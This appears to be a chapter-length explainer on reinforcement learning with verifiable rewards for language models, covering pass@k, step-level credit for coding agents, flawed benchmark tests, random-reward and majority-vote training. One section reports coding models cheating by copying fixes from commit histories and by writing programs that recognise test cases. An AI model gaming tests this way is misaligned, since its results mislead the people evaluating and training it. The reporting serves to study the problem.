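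1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions trained on checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

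*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, reports the opposite result for longer and more varied training. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, results with many attempts stagnated or got worse, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so it was not a base model in the usual sense, which complicates the comparison.

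The two results are compatible. Suppose training changes a model's chances on three problems like this:

| Problem | Chance per attempt, before | After | Solved within 256 attempts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| B | 1% | 0.01% | 92% | 3% |
| C | 0.0001% | 20% | 0.03% | almost 100% |

On a test of only A and B, average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. Anyone who ran this test would agree with Yue and colleagues. On a test of A and C, pass@1 rises from 5% to 50% and pass@256 from 50% to 100%, so the same training seems to have taught the model something new. On a test of all three, pass@256 rises only from 64% to 68%, because the loss on B mostly offsets the gain on C.

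The model can get worse at B because a group of 16 attempts contains a correct one only about 15% of the time. B therefore rarely produces a useful signal, while training on other problems keeps changing the model's behavior. The improvement on C is harder to explain, because the model had almost no chance of producing a correct attempt to reward. Suppose C requires two unusual steps, each of which the model takes one time in a thousand. Its chance of taking both is one in a million. If easier problems need only one of the steps, about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts at those problems will contain a success, which is enough to start learning. Once practice has raised the chance of each step to 45%, the model solves C about 20% of the time.

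*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, gives some experimental support for this account. They first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them. The model went on to handle longer combinations than it had practised. It already knew each function, but much of what people call new in mathematics also consists of old steps in a new combination. And a model that finds a solution once in a million attempts can't solve the problem in any useful sense.

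Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained models kept their advantage at high k on some tests. This result depends on how well the judging model recognises sound reasoning.

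DeepSeek's own figures do not settle the matter. R1 solved 27 of the AIME 2024 problems (90.0%) at least once in 64 attempts, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives no such figure for the base model. The jump to 59.0% after a few thousand examples suggests that the model already had much of the ability. In another experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size and family reached 72.6% by imitating R1's solutions. This fits the view that demonstrations can supply what marking answers right or wrong cannot, though here the demonstrations came from another model rather than from people.

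The more sceptical view still had firm supporters as of July 2026. Verma, whose handbook draws on experiments with one or a few graphics processors, titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". This is probably fair for short runs on familiar kinds of problems, but *ProRL* and the work on combining functions make it doubtful in general.

Sharpening is still valuable. A base model that solves B once in a hundred attempts helps a user only if something can pick out the correct attempt, and Jain's experiments suggest that models are often bad at this. A user who asks once and has no answer key would much rather have a model that solves A 80% of the time.

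### Scores without a known best answer

R1-Zero's mathematical rewards needed a reference answer, which many practical problems don't have. A delivery company looking for the shortest route through 500 towns may never learn whether its best route is the shortest, but it can easily check that a route visits every town and measure its length. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems of this kind with a method called RiVER.

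The model writes several programs for the same task. An evaluator runs each program on the same hidden cases, rejects invalid outputs and scores the valid ones. Lin and colleagues identify two problems with averaging each program's scores and using the result as the reward for GRPO.

The scores can have very different scales. Suppose one program finds routes of 52,000, 100 and 100 kilometres on three maps, and another finds routes of 50,000, 140 and 140. The second has the lower average because its 4% improvement on the large map outweighs its 40% longer routes on the two small ones. RiVER instead ranks the programs separately on each map, so the first program ranks higher on two of the three.

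Mediocre programs can also influence training more than the best one if there are enough of them. Suppose that one attempt scores 10, five similar attempts score 8 and two fail with 0. The average is 6.25, so the best attempt has an advantage of +3.75 and each of the five has an advantage of +1.75. The five advantages add up to +8.75, so training pushes the model harder towards the mediocre approach than towards the best one. RiVER gives the best attempt a clearly higher reward than the other valid ones. If the rewards were 1 for the best attempt, 0.2 for the other valid attempts and 0 for failures, the advantages would be +0.75 for the best attempt and −0.05 for each of the five.

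Lin and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B-0414, on just 12 tasks from AtCoder's heuristic programming contests. The models' rating ranks on a benchmark of similar tasks improved by 8.9% and 9.4%. The models also improved on conventional programming problems, where an answer either passes or fails, with average gains of 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points on benchmarks including LiveCodeBench and USACO. Training on raw scores improved the contest ratings but not performance on the conventional problems, so the method of converting scores into rewards mattered as well as the extra practice.

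The title's "without ground-truth solutions" means nobody knows the best solution, though the evaluator can still measure which of two valid routes is shorter. For tasks like these, people no longer have to supply an answer key, but they still have to write the problem, its constraints and the scoring formula. The gains on conventional problems are modest, and both models had already learned to reason before this training began. RiVER is therefore evidence that measured scores can extend such training, but not that they could have replaced the answer keys behind R1-Zero.

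## Software agents graded once at the end of a long task

Programmers already write tests for their code, so repairing software seems well suited to verifiable rewards. To train a model for this work, a developer gives it a copy of a real project and a description of a bug. The model works as an agent, which means it acts in steps. It searches the files, edits code, runs a command and uses the output to choose its next action. When it stops, a program runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed before the repair and should now pass, and the rest check that everything else still works. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

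*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 80 turns and 47,000 tokens of output per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An attempt of that length may contain a good diagnosis, a pointless search and a harmful edit, but during training the whole attempt receives a single score.

### How much a verdict can tell

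If an attempt passes with probability p, the verdict carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail grade at the end of a task provides an average of 1 bit of information when the pass rate is 50%, and about 0.08 bits when it is 1%. At 1%, a pass provides 6.6 bits because it is so rare, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure provides only 0.0145 bits.

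If a model passes a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail about 92% of the time. GRPO produces no update when every score in a group is equal, so only about one group in 13 changes the model. At 47,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write nearly five million tokens for each group that produces an update. That group usually contains a single pass, which gets an advantage of +0.875, while each failure gets −0.125. The model therefore goes a long time without an update and is then pushed strongly towards whatever one attempt happened to contain.

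Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Cui and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt had the same result and return the task to the pool. They allow more retries for hard tasks than for easy ones, hoping the model will have improved by the next try.

### Marks compared with next-token prediction

In pretraining, the text supplies the right token instead of a mark. Patel compares the two signals in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, using an answer that is one token long. If the model gave the right token a probability of p, seeing that token provides −log₂ p bits, while a mark on the model's own guess provides at most H(p) on average:

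| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a right-or-wrong mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts in the top row. It learns a lot from seeing that "The sky is" continues with "blue". If it learns only that "halcyon" is wrong, it has 99,999 tokens left to try. On average, the right answer carries at least as much information as the mark, because anyone who sees the answer can also tell whether her guess was right. The bottom row seems to favour marks only because it compares the surprise of one outcome with an average over two.

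Patel argues that the low pass rates matter most. He assumes that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing, as the power laws of pretraining suggest. Raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would then take four equal stages of computing, and pass/fail grades would be almost useless for most of them. This is a good argument against training a language model from scratch on such grades, but it is weaker after pretraining. Cui and colleagues' model passed 53.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks before they trained it, so a grade on one of those attempts carried almost a full bit of information on average.

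In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it, once the model can predict much of what comes next. A reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which lowers the figure to 0.000001. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

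Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, and that some bits are worth more than others. Much of what remains to be predicted late in pretraining can't be learned. Patel's example is a text that begins "Bob's favorite color is". The next word may be hard to predict, but seeing it doesn't help the model predict another Bob's favorite color. Some of Ord's 3 bits per token are therefore noise, and others may concern whether a writer chose "fix" or "repair". By contrast, whether a patch works is nearly always useful information for a model learning to write patches.

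A few bits can also improve a model a lot if it mainly has to choose among approaches it learned in pretraining. Picking one of 1,000 known approaches takes only about ten bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million accuracy marks carried at most one bit each, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in all. At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, its base model's pretraining text held over eight million times as much. Yet training on those marks raised its AIME score about fivefold. Patel grants that the bits from reinforcement learning may be more valuable, but says a model gets them only once it succeeds reasonably often.

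Ord explains such successes by saying that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth. He expects models trained this way to show fewer unplanned abilities. His evidence comes partly from Google DeepMind's Atari programs, where training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Those programs had no pretraining on text, so they are a weak guide to language models. After training on 12 contest tasks, the RiVER models also improved on conventional programming problems, although the two kinds of task are closely related.

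### One verdict spread over every step

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, objects to how training uses the final grade. In his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he gives the example of a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the correct answer. Training then makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". The underlying problem is known as credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit for the result.

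Over many attempts, some of these errors cancel out. Suppose an agent opens an irrelevant file in 40% of its attempts, with no effect on whether it succeeds. Training on the successful attempts encourages the habit as much as training on the failed ones discourages it, so on average nothing changes. If opening the file slightly lowers the chance of success, training will on average slightly discourage it. But a group of 8 or 16 attempts seldom matches the average, and a small effect may take a huge number of attempts to distinguish from noise.

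Cui and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. Ordinary GRPO raised their model's success rate from 53.6% to 58.2%, but the average attempt grew from 80 turns to 114. Other training methods achieved more in fewer turns, although the extra turns may have helped.

Karpathy thinks people learn differently. Nobody solves the same problem a hundred times in parallel, and someone who finds a solution looks back over it and decides what she did well and what she should change. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who finds out after ten years whether her business succeeded. Most of what she learned came from what happened along the way, much as Tolman's rats learned the maze before they found any food. An agent also observes a great deal as it works. An error message can help it correct its next edit, but if the final tests fail, training only on that result makes the good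 correction less likely along with the mistakes.

### Feedback on individual steps

One remedy is to grade the steps as well as the result. Karpathy sees the same difficulty in grading half-finished solutions that DeepSeek did, but in software, a program can partly solve this by running the tests after every edit.

SWE-MILE does this in a second copy of the project, which repeats the agent's edits and runs the tests while the agent carries on working. This adds about two seconds to an attempt. For a bug repair, the method calculates a score for each state of the project:

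score = share of failing tests repaired − 0.5 × share of working tests broken − 0.1 if any working test is broken

It then multiplies the change in this score by 0.2 to get a reward for the edit. Suppose that a bug makes four tests fail while 200 others pass:

| After | Failing tests repaired | Working tests broken | Score | Reward for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 200 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
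| Edit 2 | 2 of 4 | 10 of 200 | 0.375 | −0.025 |
| Edit 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 200 | 1 | +0.125 |

Edit 2 gets a negative reward even though the attempt succeeds. The three rewards add up to 0.2, as they would for any series of edits that ends with every test passing, so the agent can't raise the total by breaking a feature and then repairing it. SWE-MILE also rewards the agent for finding relevant files and gives earlier steps a small share of the credit for later progress. It adds these rewards to the usual comparison of final results.

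The model trained this way solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified in an average of 82 turns, while GRPO solved 58.2% in 114. The same set-up without step-level credit reached 59.4%, so the credit accounts for most of the difference. Cui and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method, which probably makes all the scores a little too high. Giving the test results too much weight hurt performance, perhaps because it discouraged exploration.

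The extra information in these rewards still comes largely from people. Programmers wrote many of the tests, and the list of relevant files comes from the dataset's annotations or the files that the original repair changed. SWE-MILE therefore makes fuller use of human work that mostly goes unused when the agent receives a single verdict.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of a step by replacing it and comparing the results. The method restores the project to its state before the step, has the model take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The step's advantage is the original result minus the new one. It is +1 if the original attempt passed and the alternative failed, and 0 if both passed, since the step apparently made no difference. A single replay can mislead because the model might also have succeeded or failed by chance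 later on.

With equal training time on the same hardware, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified with this method and 36.7% with GRPO. The benefit depends on replays taking little compute. In a smaller experiment, the method scored 36.2% and GRPO scored 33.4%, but the method's score fell to 33.2% when Li and colleagues made replays take four times as much compute. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is possible with a code repository but not after an agent has emailed a customer.

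### Guidance in words

A lower reward doesn't show the agent what it should have done instead, but a written hint can. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such hints to train software agents. The agent first tries each task alone. If it fails, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, suggests a plan, explains the mistake or points to the file that needs changing. The agent then tries again with the hint, and the tests determine whether the new attempt counts as a success. Training raises the probability of successful attempts relative to failed attempts at the same task. The researchers give the agent no hints when they evaluate it after training.

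After training with hints on 817 tasks, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct improved from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The same training without hints reached 19.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on them. Fine-tuning on successful attempts alone reached 20.8%. The differences between these three trained scores are smaller than the margins of about 3.5 points that Da and colleagues give for scores of this size. The training data also included attempts by a stronger model, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating it.

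The clearer benefit of the hints was that they helped the agent find solutions. During training, the average number of successful attempts across the 817 tasks rose from 138 without hints to 165 with them. Later, given 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with hints solved 38.4% of the problems at least once, compared with 34.2% for the model trained without them. But a model can come to depend on hints. When Da and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate attempts made with hints, it scored 16.8%, four points lower than without them.

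A program's output can also serve as written feedback. RLEF and MURPHY train models to use this output to improve their code. When Li and colleagues reran both methods with their own 14-billion-parameter model, they scored 33.5% and 35.2%, slightly below GRPO's 36.4%. This is weak evidence against such feedback, because Li and colleagues are a rival team and the agent trained with GRPO could also run code and read the output.

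### Tests that reject correct repairs

All these methods rely on the tests to identify a good repair. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They still found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

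One task asks the agent to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name scores 0. Suppose eight attempts all make the tool work, but only one happens to use the expected name. Under GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125, so training discourages seven working solutions because their function names don't match the tests. OpenAI audited a benchmark, not a training set, but developers build many training tasks from the same kind of project history, so similar flaws probably affect training rewards too.

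OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, so the models must have seen those tasks in training. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

This may help explain some very high scores. Cui and colleagues list a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, or 480 of the 500 tasks. The audit implies that at least 82 tasks are flawed, so the model must have passed at least 62 of the flawed ones. It may have memorized the original repairs or guessed what the maintainers wanted, or some of the flaws may be less serious than the engineers thought.

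OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken, while human engineers identified 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes a separate audit's lower estimate that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

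Some of the tests were too lenient, so an incomplete repair could earn full marks. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Lenient tests are easy to overlook because the result looks like a success. The February audit examined only tasks that a model often failed, so it would have missed many of these tests.

### Passing the tests by cheating

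An agent may also pass the tests without doing the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. During training, copying would earn the same reward as a real fix, so reinforcement learning would make it more likely. Developers can block the methods they know about. Cui and colleagues' system, for example, reverses any change to protected test files and penalises the agent for it, but protecting the tests doesn't stop an agent from copying an existing solution.

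Cheating also makes an agent's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously with how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

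| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

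## Training without an outside check: random rewards and majority votes

Flawed tests and cheating make an agent's reward a less reliable measure of the quality of its work. In 2025 researchers trained language models on rewards that used no answer key or test. Some assigned rewards at random, and others rewarded whatever answer the model gave most often. Researchers reported large gains in mathematics from both methods, which are hard to explain if a reward teaches by separating right answers from wrong ones.

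### Random marks and wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics. They used GRPO with the same settings each time and changed only the rule for awarding a 1 or a 0. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training. After 300 steps it had improved under every rule:

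| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most frequent answer before training | 27.1 |
| The model's most frequent answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the usual box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Giving each attempt a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward produced gains similar to those from a fair coin flip, though at different speeds. At 0% the model did not change, because every attempt received the same score.

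These rewards mostly failed outside the Qwen family. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random or wrong marks, although the OLMo models did improve when the program rewarded correct answers. Many researchers had experimented only with Qwen and could have mistaken a peculiarity of those models for a general effect of training.

Rewarding wrong answers can still improve a model because some of the reasoning behind them is correct. The researchers took the wrong answers from the model's own attempts, so many were near misses. For example, an attempt at 3x + 5 = 20 that ends with 15 gets the subtraction right and omits only the division, so rewarding it also reinforces the subtraction. Shao and colleagues add that an attempt can match the answer key only if it states a final answer that the program can read, so even a wrong key teaches the expected format.

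### A habit of writing code

The effect of random rewards needs another explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote the expected output itself, often accurately. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

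A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. If the model had used code in 95.6% of its answers, and each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, its score would have risen from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That is nearly half of the 21.4-point gain. (The calculation assumes that code would work equally well on the problems where the model had avoided it.)

Shao and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are good, which may be why the results differed so much between model families.

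The use of code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 remained, although the same restriction eliminated the gain from rewarding the format. Training may also have reduced pointless repetition.

The starting score of 49.4% may also understate what the model could do before training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same researchers, describes an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with coin-toss rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines in several papers of this kind. They argue that to claim better reasoning, a paper should at least show that the trained model beats the original model given a few worked examples, which require no training.

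### How coin tosses can push in one direction

Even a useful habit needs something to reinforce it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so when rewards are random, every attempt has an expected advantage of zero. One might therefore expect training to change the model in no consistent direction.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule that limits how far training can move the model. Training often makes several updates from one batch of attempts, so clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The limits are typically 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. A positive advantage can't raise the probability further once it is above the upper limit, and a negative advantage can't lower it further once it is below the lower limit. In either case, an advantage of the opposite sign can still move the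 probability back.

For a token whose probability started at 0.1, the clipping limits are 0.08 and 0.12, and random rewards tend to push the probability back when it crosses either limit. For a token that started at 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. Because no probability can exceed 1, this token never reaches its upper limit, and clipping can only push it up. Over many updates, the model becomes even more likely to write what it already tended to write.

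When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer produced a dependable gain within 650 steps. By chance, some runs improved and others got worse. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvement in ability.

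Others doubt that clipping has such a large effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, describes a rival explanation in which the clipping bias is too small to provide a signal and the model's strength matters more. Evidence for this explanation includes gains on models outside the Qwen family. The review describes the question as open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

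### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly.

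These figures are very hard to explain without memorization. One truncated problem began "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which is too little to deduce the rest of the question. A related Qwen model still supplied the rest, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions with random numbers, which the model could not have seen. Only correct marks produced steady improvement on these. Random marks made training unstable. Inverted marks, which gave 1 to every incorrect answer and 0 to every correct one, quickly damaged the model's ability, as one would expect from a marker who swaps ticks and crosses. (The wrong answer keys in Shao and colleagues' experiment were milder, since they rewarded one plausible mistake per problem and no others.)

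The case against MATH-500 as a test for these models is convincing, and Shao and colleagues' own results support it. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Memorization may not explain everything, though, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

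The clipping and memorization explanations are also compatible. Clipping would explain how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, and that push could strengthen solutions the model has partly memorized.

Even the wording of a prompt can determine the effect of random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The rewards were equally uninformative with and without the instruction, so the difference must have come from the instruction and what the model already associated with it.

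### Rewarding the most frequent answer

A majority vote is a less extreme substitute for an answer key than random rewards. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced by Zuo and colleagues in 2025, a model trains on test questions without their answers. It attempts each question many times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The program recounts the votes as the model changes.

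Suppose two models each make ten attempts at 3x + 5 = 20:

| Model | Answer | Attempts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| First | 25/3 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| First | 15 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Second | 15 | 5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Second | 25/3 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The vote is as good as an answer key for the first model. Training the second model on its vote makes 15 more likely and the correct answer less likely, so 15 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

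He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that an answer which keeps winning ends up with all the probability. If training ran each round to its optimum, a majority with share p would move to

new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, the share of attempts that answer 15 would go from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% in three rounds, while the correct answer fell from 30% to about 3%. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but in the same direction.

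TTRL's results don't fit this account, in which voting can make a model more consistent but can't change which answer wins. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Maj@64 is the share of problems whose most frequent answer among 64 attempts is correct. After training, even the average single attempt was right more often than the original vote. If training had only strengthened each problem's original most frequent answer, neither figure would have risen above 66.4%.

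Random rewards also produced large gains for this model on this test, so the rise by itself is poor evidence for voting. Wilson and colleagues' experiment provides somewhat better evidence. They trained a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on a separate collection of problems and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66. That rate, 19.7%, is well above the 7.3% the researchers found when they split the trained model's attempts into two halves and counted how often a majority that was wrong in one half was right in the other. Only three of the 68 initially correct majorities became wrong.

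### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues explain these repairs by the combined effect of all the problems in a batch. GRPO sums the updates from every problem in the batch, 256 in their training runs, and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The first training batch included 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong, and the researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

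For this to work, the pushes from correct labels must add up faster than the errors. The cosine between two pushes measures how far they agree, with 1 meaning the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite ones. For B pushes of length 1 with an average cosine of ρ between them,

length of the sum = √(B · (1 + (B − 1) · ρ))

Suppose 256 correct pushes, each of length 1, have an average pairwise cosine of 0.02. Their sum has a length of about 40. If 80 wrong labels each add an error of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the errors largely cancel, and their sum has a length of about 9. If all 80 errors pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of 80, twice that of the correct signal.

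The measured values resemble the favourable case. The average cosine between correct pushes was 0.022 on problems with a correct majority and 0.0066 on problems with a wrong majority. For the errors that voting introduced, it was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. A plausible explanation is that careful working helps across different problems, while mistakes such as forgetting to divide and misreading a diagram have little in common.

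### Marks flipped at random

Wilson and colleagues also prove an exact result for the simplest kind of error. Suppose that a careless marker flips each mark with probability e, independently of everything else. If the true mark r is 1, the expected mark is 1 − e. If r is 0, it is e. A single formula covers both cases:

expected mark = e + (1 − 2e) · r

GRPO then subtracts the group's average. The first e is the same for every attempt, so it disappears, and in the plain version of the method

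expected advantage = (1 − 2e) · true advantage

The update is a sum weighted by the advantages, so it shrinks by the same factor and keeps its direction. For example, the four attempts from the beginning have true marks of 1, 0, 0 and 0. With e = 0.2, their expected marks are 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.35. The expected advantages are therefore +0.45 for the correct attempt and −0.15 for each of the others, which is 0.6 times the true values of +0.75 and −0.25.

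At e = 0.5 the reward is a coin toss and the factor is zero, which is why Shao and colleagues had to look to clipping to explain a push in any direction. At e = 1 the factor is −1, so a marker who swaps every tick and cross pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. In between, individual flips still add noise, but a larger batch averages it out.

### How many errors a verifier can make

A real verifier seldom makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The tests that OpenAI audited, for example, rejected many correct repairs, while other tests let incomplete ones through. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out a condition for this more general case:

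J = share of correct attempts accepted − share of incorrect attempts accepted

J is the average mark of a correct attempt minus the average mark of an incorrect one. With random flips it is (1 − e) − e, the same 1 − 2e as before. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, wrong answers disappear if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. If J is zero, the marks favor neither right nor wrong answers. Errors that leave J positive slow the learning but don't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted marks, and accuracy on held-out tasks rose or fell according to the sign of J.

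By this standard, a test suite that rejects half of all correct programs could still be useful for training, provided it also rejects nearly all incorrect ones. But the model must sometimes write correct programs to learn from them, and J is an average that can hide a serious problem. Suppose a suite accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones, so that J is 0.8. If that 10% consists of the programs that recognise the test cases and print the expected output, those programs always pass, more often than correct ones do. A model that happens to write such a program will learn to write more of them. *Checking the Checkers* makes the related point that a model too weak to produce an exploitable error cannot learn to exploit it. A stronger model may therefore need a better verifier.

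J is −0.71 for the second model's vote on the equation, because the vote accepted none of the three correct attempts but five of the seven incorrect ones. Rad and colleagues' theory, like He and colleagues', treats each problem separately, so it makes the same pessimistic prediction for this problem.

### Errors that follow a rule

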